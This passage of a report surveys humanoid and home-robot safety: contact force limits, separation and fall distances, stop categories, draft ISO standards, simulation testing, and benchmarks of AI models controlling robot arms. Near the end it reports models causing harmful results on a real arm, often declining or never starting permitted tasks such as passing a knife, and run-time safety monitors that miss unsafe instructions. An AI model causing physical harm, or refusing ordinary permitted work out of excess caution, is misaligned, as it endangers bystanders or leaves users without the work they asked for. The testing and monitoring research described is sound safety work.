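Koetsier also reports that Erikk Cass, the data vendor quoted earlier, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to learn from failures. Judging by the public records, humanoids do seem to be behind. Shelton acknowledged to the senators that robot makers owe the public a safety case backed by data.

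### A usable record

A robot already records most of what a useful report would need, including its software version, its movements and who was controlling it. The maker would have to add up the hours, count a few kinds of event using fixed definitions and publish the results every month. The row below is an invented example.

| Entry | Robot and software | Setting | Hours within 2 metres of a person | Of which remotely driven | Interventions to prevent harm | Interventions to finish the task | Near misses | Contacts and injuries |
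|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVENTED EXAMPLE, May | Home robot, version 4.1 | 40 homes, 11 with children under six | 900 (of 2,400 in all) | 140 | 14 | 190 | 6 | 2 contacts, 1 bruise |

The hours near people matter most, because a robot can't bump into anyone in an empty house. Two unwanted contacts in 2,400 hours is 0.8 per 1,000 hours, but over the 900 hours when somebody was close, the rate is 2.2 per 1,000. With only two contacts, the 95% interval for the second rate runs from about 0.3 to 8, so a sensible buyer would wait for data from more months or more homes before comparing this robot with another.

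Each contact also needs a short account. In the invented example, one might read: "The robot was folding towels under its learned policy. A four-year-old reached into the basket, and the gripper closed on her wrist for half a second before the force limit released it. She had a bruise. Her father reported the contact, which our monitoring had not flagged." The last sentence would embarrass the company, but an engineer would most want to read it, because the company uses the same monitoring in the other 39 homes.

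Companies reasonably worry that a maker that counts near misses carefully will look more dangerous than one that hardly looks for them. Fixed definitions help, such as counting every time a part moving faster than a stated speed comes within 10 centimetres of a person. It would also help if an outside auditor checked a random sample of hours against the robot's own recordings, with the householders' consent, and published the share of events the maker had missed.

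## Engineering tests of contact, falling and stopping

An engineer can measure how hard a robot's arm pushes, or how far the robot travels before it stops, without waiting for an accident. The tests require only a force sensor and a few dozen trial stops. Factories have used such tests for decades, mostly on arms bolted to the floor. Humanoids are harder to test because they can fall over, and pressing the stop button sometimes causes the fall.

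### From hazard to protective function

Engineers first list the hazards in normal operation, cleaning and repair. They remove what they can through design changes, such as rounding a sharp edge or choosing a weaker motor. They then assign each remaining hazard a protective function, which is a fixed response to a fixed trigger. For example, the arm stops if someone opens the gate, or if the arm exceeds 250 millimetres a second while a technician stands beside it to program it.

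The engineers then decide how reliable each function must be. Under ISO 13849, the standard for the protective parts of machine controls, they set a required performance level based on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people come near it and whether a person could get out of the way. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft standard for service robots such as domestic assistants, uses similar factors.

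| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures of the function |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to respond, but it hurts someone only if that person needs the function before anyone notices the fault. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day runs for about 5.8 million hours a year, so a level d function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between about once every two years and six times a year.

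Engineers can reach level d with ordinary parts by using two that check each other. Suppose a circuit that stops the arm fails dangerously once in 200,000 hours on average, which is level b. If engineers add a second circuit that can also stop the arm, but no checks, the first could fail unnoticed in its third year and the second in its ninth. Over 20 years of continuous running, the chance of both failing would be about one in three, which gives an average failure rate in level c.

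Now suppose that the circuits test each other every day and stop the robot if either has failed. The arm loses its protection only if both circuits fail on the same day, and the chance of that is

(24/200,000)² ≈ 0.000000014

or less than one failure per billion hours. Real systems do much worse than this, because overheating or a shared software bug can disable both circuits at once. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the function fails about once in 4 million hours, which is level d. At that point a third identical circuit would add almost nothing, and the engineers would do better to build the second one differently from the first.

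Engineers also test the design by damaging it. A tester pulls out a sensor cable or shorts a wire while the arm is moving, and confirms that the other circuit stops the arm. This takes far less time than running the robot long enough to show the same failure rate directly, but it relies on the engineers having thought of the right faults.

A performance level applies to one function, not to the whole robot. A laser scanner at ankle height might work for 10 million hours without a fault and never detect someone leaning over the robot from a platform, because the engineers pointed it at the wrong place.

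### Limiting force and pressure

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the first part, for robot manufacturers, came out in 2006, and the second, on installing robots, in 2011. ISO revised both in 2025, and a trade association published the American version that September, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). ISO 10218:2025 protects people who share a space with a moving robot in two main ways. The robot can hit them so gently that contact does no real harm, or it can stop before contact.

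The force a robot may apply to a person depends on the part of the body it touches. ISO published limits for each part in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since incorporated that guidance into ISO 10218. Under the 2016 figures, a robot may press steadily on a hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65 newtons. Except on the head, the limits double for a brief blow from which the body can recoil.

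Pressure needs its own limits because the same force does more damage through a small area. A force of 140 newtons is a firm push when spread over a flat pad of 50 square centimetres, but through the half-square-centimetre corner of a metal bracket it produces a pressure of 280 newtons per square centimetre, well over the limit for the chest. An arm that passes the test with an empty gripper can therefore fail it while holding a bracket.

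The force limit also determines how fast the arm may move. If the chest behaves like a spring with stiffness *k*, the energy it absorbs by the time the force reaches *F* is

E = F²/(2k) = 280²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

using the specification's stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass would deliver that energy to an adult's torso at about 0.6 metres a second, which is a slow reach. Testers check the result with an instrument that has a spring and a soft pad to imitate the body part. They put it in the arm's path, at the places where a person could be hit or trapped, and record the peak force and pressure.

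Other tests used crash dummies from the car industry, which Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center hit with robot arms in the 2000s. They found that a blunt blow at up to 2 metres a second was unlikely to injure the head seriously if the head was free to move, but that a heavy arm could severely harm someone trapped against a wall. Robot arms in homes will often work near walls, worktops and chair backs, where they could trap someone.

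The pressure limits come from tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain, so they suit factories better than homes. A toddler's chest is softer and lighter than an adult's, and a toddler's head is at the height of a humanoid's hands.

### Keeping a separation distance

With the other protection, the robot may move fast but must stop before it can touch anyone. The engineers calculate how far away the person must be when the robot starts to react:

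S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's, t_r is the robot's reaction time, t_b is its braking time and *m* is a margin for errors in locating either of them. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot approaching at 1.5. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily for 0.7 seconds, and the engineers add a 0.2-metre margin.

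| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.8 | 1.28 |
| The robot moves before it brakes | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 |
| The robot moves while it brakes | ½ × 1.5 × 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Margin | | 0.20 |
| Total | | about 2.2 |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person walking, so even a stationary robot would need a fair distance if it took 0.8 seconds to make its arms safe. Testers measure the stopping time at full speed with the heaviest load the robot is allowed to carry, because both make it longer.

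A humanoid needs more room because it may topple as it stops. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* adds a term for the fall zone, the area that a falling humanoid sweeps through, to the formula for the distance needed between robot and person. Synapticon, which supplies robot makers, points out that no classical standard for industrial robots includes this term. For a 1.7-metre-tall robot falling straight towards the person, the distance rises to about 3.9 metres.

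Even that may not be enough. A stiff robot of this height takes a little over a second to fall from a slight lean, and someone who kept walking would cover another 2 metres in that time. A cautious engineer would want nearly 6 metres, or good evidence that the robot stays upright when it stops.

A slower robot needs less distance to brake, but it can fall just as far. 宋 reports that China has published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. At that speed, with the same braking force as before, a robot would need about 0.8 metres to stop before reaching the person in the example, but still about 2.5 metres if it might topple.

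### Stopping a machine that has to balance

The simplest way to stop a factory arm in an emergency is to cut its power. Springs then clamp brakes onto the joints and the arm stops. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. It is very dependable because it doesn't need a working motor, battery or computer, and a power failure has the same effect as pressing the emergency stop button.

A standing humanoid collapses when it loses power. Brakes in every joint wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot frozen in mid-stride would tip over. The humanoid study group of the IEEE, an engineering association, notes that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control (IEEE, 2025).

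Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit would fall if communication between the two failed. Agility later moved the controller on board, where it could also step in if the main software made a bad decision.

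The later Digit uses a category 1 stop, in which the motors stay powered until the robot comes to a controlled halt. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this lets Digit stop gently without falling over. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard controller provides protective functions at performance level d.

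Unlike a factory arm, a legged robot relies on its legs, battery and balance software throughout a category 1 stop, so they become part of the protective function. A level d controller can reliably command the stop, but the robot may still fall if a knee motor has just burned out. When the power goes off at the end of the stop, the robot must be in a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting.

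Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping halfway through a task can also create new dangers. A robot may be holding a heavy box over someone's feet or have one foot on a step. Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with an approved plan for ending the task.

Testers could do the same for falls. If they stopped a walking humanoid at 300 random moments and it never fell, they could say with 95% confidence that it falls in fewer than 1% of stops. But in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each stop once a day, a 1% rate would still mean ten falls a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 stops without a fall, which is feasible with several robots on padded floors.

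### The energy of a fall

A robot with a mass of 70 kilograms and its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor stores

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

which it releases if it falls flat. That is nearly 400 times the 1.6 joules in the chest example. A 6-kilogram bowling ball would have the same energy after dropping about 10 metres.

A person under the robot wouldn't absorb all 620 joules of the fall. The floor takes some, and the robot's joints take more if they bend on the way down. The robot also speeds up as it falls, so it would hit an adult near the start of the fall less hard than a child on the floor. The head of a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall would reach the floor at about 7 metres a second. But even a few per cent of that energy is far more than the contact limits allow, so keeping the robot's hands within those limits doesn't make a humanoid of this weight safe in a fall.

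The maker must therefore build a lighter robot, make falls very rare or keep people out of the fall zone. Sárosi lists control methods that cope with falls and hardware failures as one recent trend in safety research. A robot that bends its knees and turns away from a bystander as it falls should do less harm than one that stays rigid.

Measured results are much harder to find for robots falling onto people than for robot arms. Agility's account of its safety work contains no measured fall rates, stopping distances or impact forces. The car industry already has crash dummies the size of a three-year-old, and a maker could measure the impacts by toppling its robot onto one, with and without whatever the robot does to soften its fall.

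### Digit 5, which kneels when people come near

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, works in the same space as people but relies on keeping a safe distance from them rather than on gentle contact. The company calls this cooperative safety. In Tech Briefs, Melonie Wise, then at Agility, contrasted it with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time.

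Digit uses several kinds of sensor and an onboard NVIDIA computer to detect people nearby. It can then steer around them, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). Lights and sounds warn people when Digit is about to move, according to Claims Journal.

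In the promotional video, Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this as cowering, but there is a good mechanical reason for it. If the 70-kilogram robot in the example lowered its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres, the energy of a fall would drop from about 620 to 275 joules, and the robot would not reach as far if it toppled.

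The corner is a hard test because a robot that needs 3.9 metres doesn't have enough room if it first sees the person 2 metres away. It would have to slow down before every blind corner or get the information from elsewhere. Agility is working on the second approach with FORT Robotics, whose systems give Digit information from beyond its own sensors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). FORT also supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot.

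Kneeling has to be very reliable, because Digit might kneel 50 times a shift in a busy aisle. If it lost its balance once in 10,000 attempts, each robot would fall about once in 200 shifts, every time with someone nearby. Agility could show how reliable kneeling is by publishing how many times its robots have knelt in tests and how many times they fell.

Separation also takes up a lot of floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put each of 150 robots inside plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20, presumably in feet, which is about 19 square metres per robot. A circle with a radius of 3.9 metres covers 48 square metres. The circle moves with the robot and matters only when someone enters it, but robots in a crowded warehouse could still spend much of the day kneeling, and a robot in a typical living room could not stand up while anyone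 was at home.

Digit 5 had not yet been certified when NVIDIA described the plan for certifying it. NVIDIA and Agility intend to check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against ISO 13849 and other standards before an outside body makes the final decision. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. Agility says it built Digit to meet standards including ISO 13849 and ISO 10218, but neither covers a robot that falls over.

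### Standards still in draft

Existing standards don't fully cover humanoids. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in factories.

Agility is helping to write the new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft, an early version that the committee's experts review before a wider vote. No machine-specific standard for such robots had been published by August, according to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026). On 6 December,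 Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) described the international standards for humanoids as still in development.

ISO 25785-1 will leave large gaps even when it is finished. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. The standard could therefore cover a humanoid only while software is driving it, even though the robot would fall just as hard under an operator's control. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

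The relevant standard for home robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, entered the final approval stage on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it there in June 2026. As far as public listings show, it had not been published by early December. The 2024 draft has clauses on losing balance while carrying a load, losing balance in a collision, physical contact with people and the robot's autonomous decisions, all hazards that a humanoid would pose in a home.

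The 2024 draft also excludes robots made before the new edition's publication date. If the final edition keeps that clause, the first NEO robots, which 1X hopes to deliver by the end of 2026, may never come under the new requirements. The effect of this depends partly on the legal force of standards, which differs between countries.

### Should safety depend on learned components?

Many safety engineers want to keep learned software out of the protective functions. Synapticon's design separates a predictable safety loop from the AI that controls the robot. Michael Bearman argues the same for warehouses in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026). The Italian company Generative Bionics combines independent safety controls with a skin that senses touch and nearby objects, and plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

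Separating this layer from the robot's policy makes it easier to test, because engineers can list the faults of a simple circuit and test each one. Nobody can yet do that for a policy with billions of learned parameters. The layer also stays the same when the policy changes, so a speed limit that the policy can't override works equally well after each update.

The opposing view is that a simple safety layer detects too little for a robot to do useful work near people. A scanner that treats every object alike would stop the robot from approaching a table, let alone handing a cup to the person sitting at it. To hand over the cup, the robot has to distinguish fingers from the handle, and on this view only learned perception can do that well. NVIDIA writes that "AI-driven safety is the key", though it sells the computers that such safety would run on.

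Learned perception is still far from meeting the usual targets. If people approached a warehouse robot 20 times an hour and its detector missed one approach in 10,000, it would miss someone about every 500 hours. To match the minimum for level d, it would have to miss fewer than one in 20 million. Better electronics wouldn't help, because a detector can overlook a crouching worker even when every component is working normally.

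Agility uses both approaches. Its onboard safety controller is a conventional industrial computer, but Digit 5 relies on AI to detect people. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on using AI in protective functions. Agility argues that makers should measure how often the AI fails and whether the system can detect its own failures, and should keep checking after delivery in case performance declines. These requirements are sensible, but Agility hasn't yet published figures showing how close Digit 5 comes to meeting them.

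The disagreement depends on what the learned component is allowed to do. If it can only make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing it near someone who looks unsteady, the simple layer still protects people when the component is wrong. The component will cause some unnecessary stops, which carry a small risk of their own on a humanoid. But if the robot may move at full speed because the component has detected nobody nearby, people's safety depends on the component being right. This appears to be the case for Digit 5, since its detector replaces the physical barrier.

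### What a separate layer cannot catch

Suppose a home robot carries a pan of hot oil from the stove to the sink while a child plays on the kitchen floor. The separate layer checks the robot's speed, the force in its arms and its distance from people. The robot walks slowly, touches nobody and passes a metre and a half from the child, so every reading is within its limit. A sensible adult still would not carry the pan that way.

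The protective stop could itself cause the injury. If the child stands up and the robot brakes from 1.5 metres a second in 0.7 seconds, the surface of the oil tilts by about 12 degrees. In a pan 28 centimetres wide, the oil rises about 3 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. The oil spills forwards, towards the child. Braking harder would shorten the separation distance but throw the oil further. If the robot knelt, it would bring the pan down to the height of the child's face.

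An engineer could add a rule that forbids hot liquids near children, but the robot would need learned perception to recognize that a pan holds oil and that a shape under a table is a child. It would also need learned perception to recognize that it is offering a knife blade first or leaving a plastic bag in a cot. A safety layer that measures only speed, force and distance cannot detect these hazards, because they depend on what the objects are. The draft of ISO 25785-1 avoids a similar problem in factories by leaving out hazards posed by dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids.

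Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks that when a robot has to fall back on collision avoidance, something went wrong much earlier in its decisions. In the oil example, the mistake was setting off before the child had left the kitchen.

A maker can deal with much of this by restricting the robot's tasks. If the robot may not carry hot liquids, blades or glass while anyone else is in the room, there are far fewer hazards for the separate layer to miss, although the software still has to recognise those objects. Buyers would get a less useful robot at first, but the maker could relax the restrictions one at a time as tests of the robot's judgement about hazards justified it.

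## Simulation and hazard-scenario tests

Some hazards, such as a child crawling in front of a robot carrying hot oil, rarely occur in ordinary operation. If this happened once in 10,000 hours of housework, a 1,000-hour trial would have only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester with a mannequin and a pan of cold water could stage it 50 times in a day, and a simulator could run it thousands of times overnight.

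### How a scenario test works

Testers start with a list of hazards from accident records, near misses and their own analysis of the machine. They turn each hazard into a scene and vary the details, such as how fast the child moves, how full the pan is and whether a table hides the child until the last second. They run the same software in every version and score what happens, for example whether the robot touched anyone, how hard, and where the oil went. Finally, they weight the results by how often each scene occurs in real use:

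expected injuries per hour = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Here *f* is how many times an hour a scene occurs and *p* is the chance of an injury when it does. Suppose a child reaches into the laundry basket once in 100 hours, and the robot hurts the child in one of every 10,000 such scenes. That adds one injury per million hours. If the hot-oil scene occurs once in 10,000 hours but causes an injury one time in 50, it adds two. A tester who ran each scene 1,000 times and ignored how often each occurs would report a pass rate of about 99%, and could raise it by adding easy scenes.

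The weights are often the least certain numbers in the calculation, because hardly anyone has counted how often toddlers crawl towards people carrying pans.

### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that Waymo ran before it removed the safety drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover emergencies that other road users cause, such as a driver running a red light.

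The engineers began with scenes they had used for Waymo's earlier service in suburban Chandler, Arizona. The cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, so the engineers added people breaking away from a crowd, scooter riders swerving out of a crossing and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. For most scenes, real cars and people acted out the movements at safe distances on a closed track while a car's sensors recorded them. The engineers could then move the other road users closer or speed them up in simulation.

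The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The engineers ran each one with Waymo's software and again with a model of a sober human driver who never looks away from the danger. The model's reaction time comes from recordings of real drivers. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, which no real driver can do. To pass, Waymo's software had to do at least as well as the model in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, both in total collisions and in those likely to cause serious injury, so that good results with cars could not offset bad results with pedestrians.

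The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Waymo (2022) gives some idea of the standard. In simulations based on real fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 10 of 16 collisions (62.5%) and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's simulated car avoided 12, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

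Simulated collision totals alone can also make a more cautious update look worse. One update made the car brake early and hard for a pedestrian whom the previous version would have passed closely, and the number of simulated collisions in that group rose. The engineers accepted the update because it was more cautious and still met the standard.

Waymo doesn't weight these scenarios by how often they occur, so they can't produce a crash rate. They also leave out sensor failures and dangers the car itself creates, so they were unlikely to reveal the school-bus fault.

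Before each launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do, so if it is wrong about these scenarios, it should make the car look more dangerous than it is.

### TeraSim and an estimated crash rate

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a crash rate in *TeraSim*. Their simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians move like those in recordings of real traffic and occasionally do something dangerous, about as often as crash statistics suggest. Waiting for such events would take too long even in simulation, so the program makes them more common and corrects the estimate afterwards. If it makes a reckless cut-in 1,000 times as likely as it is on real roads, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues say this makes the estimate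 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The study tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. Over about 6,000 runs, the estimated rate was 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. The planner received the exact position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so errors by cameras and other sensors did not affect this rate. The result is not evidence about the software in commercial taxis, such as Waymo's or Tesla's.

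Sun and colleagues put the planner's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate, which they take to be 1.86 per million miles. That figure appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Using the 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles given earlier, the planner's rate is about 1,300 times the human rate, and no plausible correction for unreported crashes would make the planner look safe.

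The paper doesn't compare the estimate with Autoware's record on real roads. That omission matters less for a bad result than for a good one. One crash in 240 simulated miles is reason enough to keep the planner from driving unsupervised, even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. If the estimate had been one crash in a million miles, a tenfold error would determine whether the planner was better or worse than people.

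### Does simulated success predict real success?

A traffic simulator mostly has to predict where objects will move, but a simulator for robot arms also has to predict what happens when the robot touches them. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) concludes that this makes robot handling harder to simulate than driving. Researchers check their simulators by running the same policies on simulated and real robots and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that real scores rise exactly in line with simulated ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

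*X2Real* (2026) copied a real test booth in simulation, matching its lights, objects and robot, and tested a policy trained only on recordings from real robots. The policy's simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks but only 0.74 across all tasks, so the simulated scores accounted for about 55% of the variation in the real ones. In one task the policy succeeded every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation, but it used a different method in each. That would be a serious problem for a safety test, because one way of reaching a cup may pass much closer to somebody's hand than another.

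A simulator can rank policies well and still misestimate their success rates. In *GSWorld* (2025), the simulated success rate was 6 to 20 percentage points below the real one in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was in pouring sauce, where one policy succeeded 60% of the time in reality and 40% in simulation.

Some newer simulators use a video model instead of programmed physics. Engineers train the model on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the predicted images, the model predicts the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' scores in such a model and their places on the leaderboard of RoboArena, the multi-laboratory trials described earlier. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one type of AI chip. Such models are very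 useful for choosing which policy to try next.

Safety testers need to know how failures end, but video models have a worrying bias towards showing success. The older models tested in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes showed a completed task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to their results suggests that a policy that never succeeded would have scored about 9%. DreamTrue's training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this was measured against a physics simulator, not real robots. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that video models made tasks too easy, although it had only five real trials for each policy and task. Scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high as well. Its test scenes resembled those in the simulator's training data, so its strong correlations may not hold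 in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robot makers could adopt Waymo's rule by staging a few dozen scenes with a soft mannequin. They would trust the simulator only if it predicted at least as many contacts, and at least as much force, as they measured in the staged scenes.

### Why touch, cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate

When a simulated robot touches something, a small error in position can cause a large error in the predicted force. With the chest stiffness used earlier, 25,000 newtons per metre, misplacing the robot's hand by 5 millimetres changes the predicted force by 125 newtons, and the limit for steady force on the chest is 140 newtons. Errors in friction can also make predictions wrong. Two fingers that each press with force *F* can hold a weight of up to 2μF, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. If each finger presses with 5 newtons, they can hold a 400-gram mug when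 μ is 0.5 but will drop it if the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.3. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their video model closely reproduced an arm's movements, but that realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

Cloth has no fixed shape, so a simulator typically treats it as thousands of linked points. Where the cloth folds, its surfaces can press together, slide or stick, and a small early error can change whether a simulated sleeve hangs free or catches on a wrist. Liquids split and splash, and engineers often approximate this motion coarsely to keep the simulation fast. The simulation might then correctly predict how much soup reaches the bowl but miss the few drops that scald someone.

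People are even harder to simulate because they react to the robot. TeraSim could learn from large amounts of recorded traffic, but there is no comparable record of how toddlers behave around humanoid robots. If the simulated toddler always steps back when the robot approaches, the robot will look safer than it is.

### Can robot models recognise danger?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether AI models recognise physical danger. The original test showed a model pictures and written situations and scored how often its safety judgements matched people's (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025).

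Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, made the test much harder. They based many of its scenes on reports from American emergency departments. One scene describes a three-year-old boy with a pill in his mouth that came from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and decide whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would help. Five people answered the same questions to set the correct answers.

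| Material | What the model has to do | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenes | Name the likely injury | The three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| The same scenes | Judge how an action changes the danger | The best score was 74% |
| 287 short videos | Give the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | The best model was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
| 164 images with a rule for the robot | Point only to objects the rule allows | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

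Two of the leading models were also 27 and 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text. The researchers dropped scenes on which people disagreed too much, which made the scoring fairer but removed some of the ambiguous situations a home robot would meet.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and hands the movements to a separate policy. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for it. Google did publish a chart of two other safety tests, which Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog, transcribed:

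| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The score improved a lot in four months, but 93.0% doesn't show how many of the errors were missed people and how many were false alarms. Even if only a tenth were missed people, the detector would still miss people far more often than once in 20 million approaches, the rate performance level d would require in the warehouse example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

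### Naming a danger and avoiding it

Asking a model about a picture makes the task easier, because the question prompts it to look for danger. A working robot has to notice the danger while doing something else, then choose a safe movement and complete it in time. An error of 0.75 seconds in a video test lowers the score by a few points, but a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Utomo also reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. The same person could walk 1.6 metres between images, which is further than the distance in Google's proximity test.

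*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what general-purpose AI models do when they control a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In some tasks, the instruction is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the danger lies in carrying out the task or appears suddenly, as when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The benchmark also counts near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

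On the real arm, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had a harmful result in two of the 13 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in three, GPT-6.1 Sol in five and Grok 4.7 in ten. Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, although it could very probably have explained why that is a bad idea if asked.

Simulated and real results also differed in tasks involving people. In simulation, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a knife. On the real arm, none of Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon completed either task safely, and in many trials they never started. Too much caution is better than an injury, but simulation results that differ this much from the robot's real behaviour around people can't be the main evidence that it is safe near them.

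### Monitors that work while the robot does

A run-time monitor checks a robot during a task and can make it slow down, stop or ask for help. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the monitor scores how much the latest images and movements differ from those of successful attempts and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but interrupts more successful attempts. The paper measures false alarms, meaning alarms during successful attempts, and the average time to an alarm during failed ones. That average includes only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that missed most failures could still have a short average time.

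Unfamiliar scenes are hard to recognise because many modern policies vary their movements even when they are working normally. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a more specific warning sign, in which a policy's plans conflict from one moment to the next. For example, a robot may start to move around a cup on the left, switch to the right, and hit the cup. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to give an earlier warning by predicting the result of each movement before the robot makes it.

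Zhu and colleagues tested a related safeguard, LEASH, which uses a fast AI model to check each instruction, proposed movement and gripper release against the camera images. In simulation, the instruction check missed about half of the unsafe instructions. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same written safety rules, refused the ones it missed. More than 99.9% of the movements that the later checks approved for these two models were safe. This figure is weak evidence that the checks work, because if only one proposed movement in 1,000 were unsafe, a check that approved everything would score 99.9%.

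False alarms are harder to measure separately. Astra achieved a safe success in 80.8% of simulated runs with the fast checker and 88.4% with a slower, more capable one, and caused no harm with either. The fast checker probably blocked some safe movements, but the slower one took about 20 seconds per check, which is too slow when a child is running across the room.

Overall, LEASH cut Astra's harmful results in simulation from 11% to none in 276 runs. On the real arm, four of the five models had no harmful results in 13 runs. By the zero-failure calculation, 13 runs without a harmful result rule out only harm rates above about 21%.

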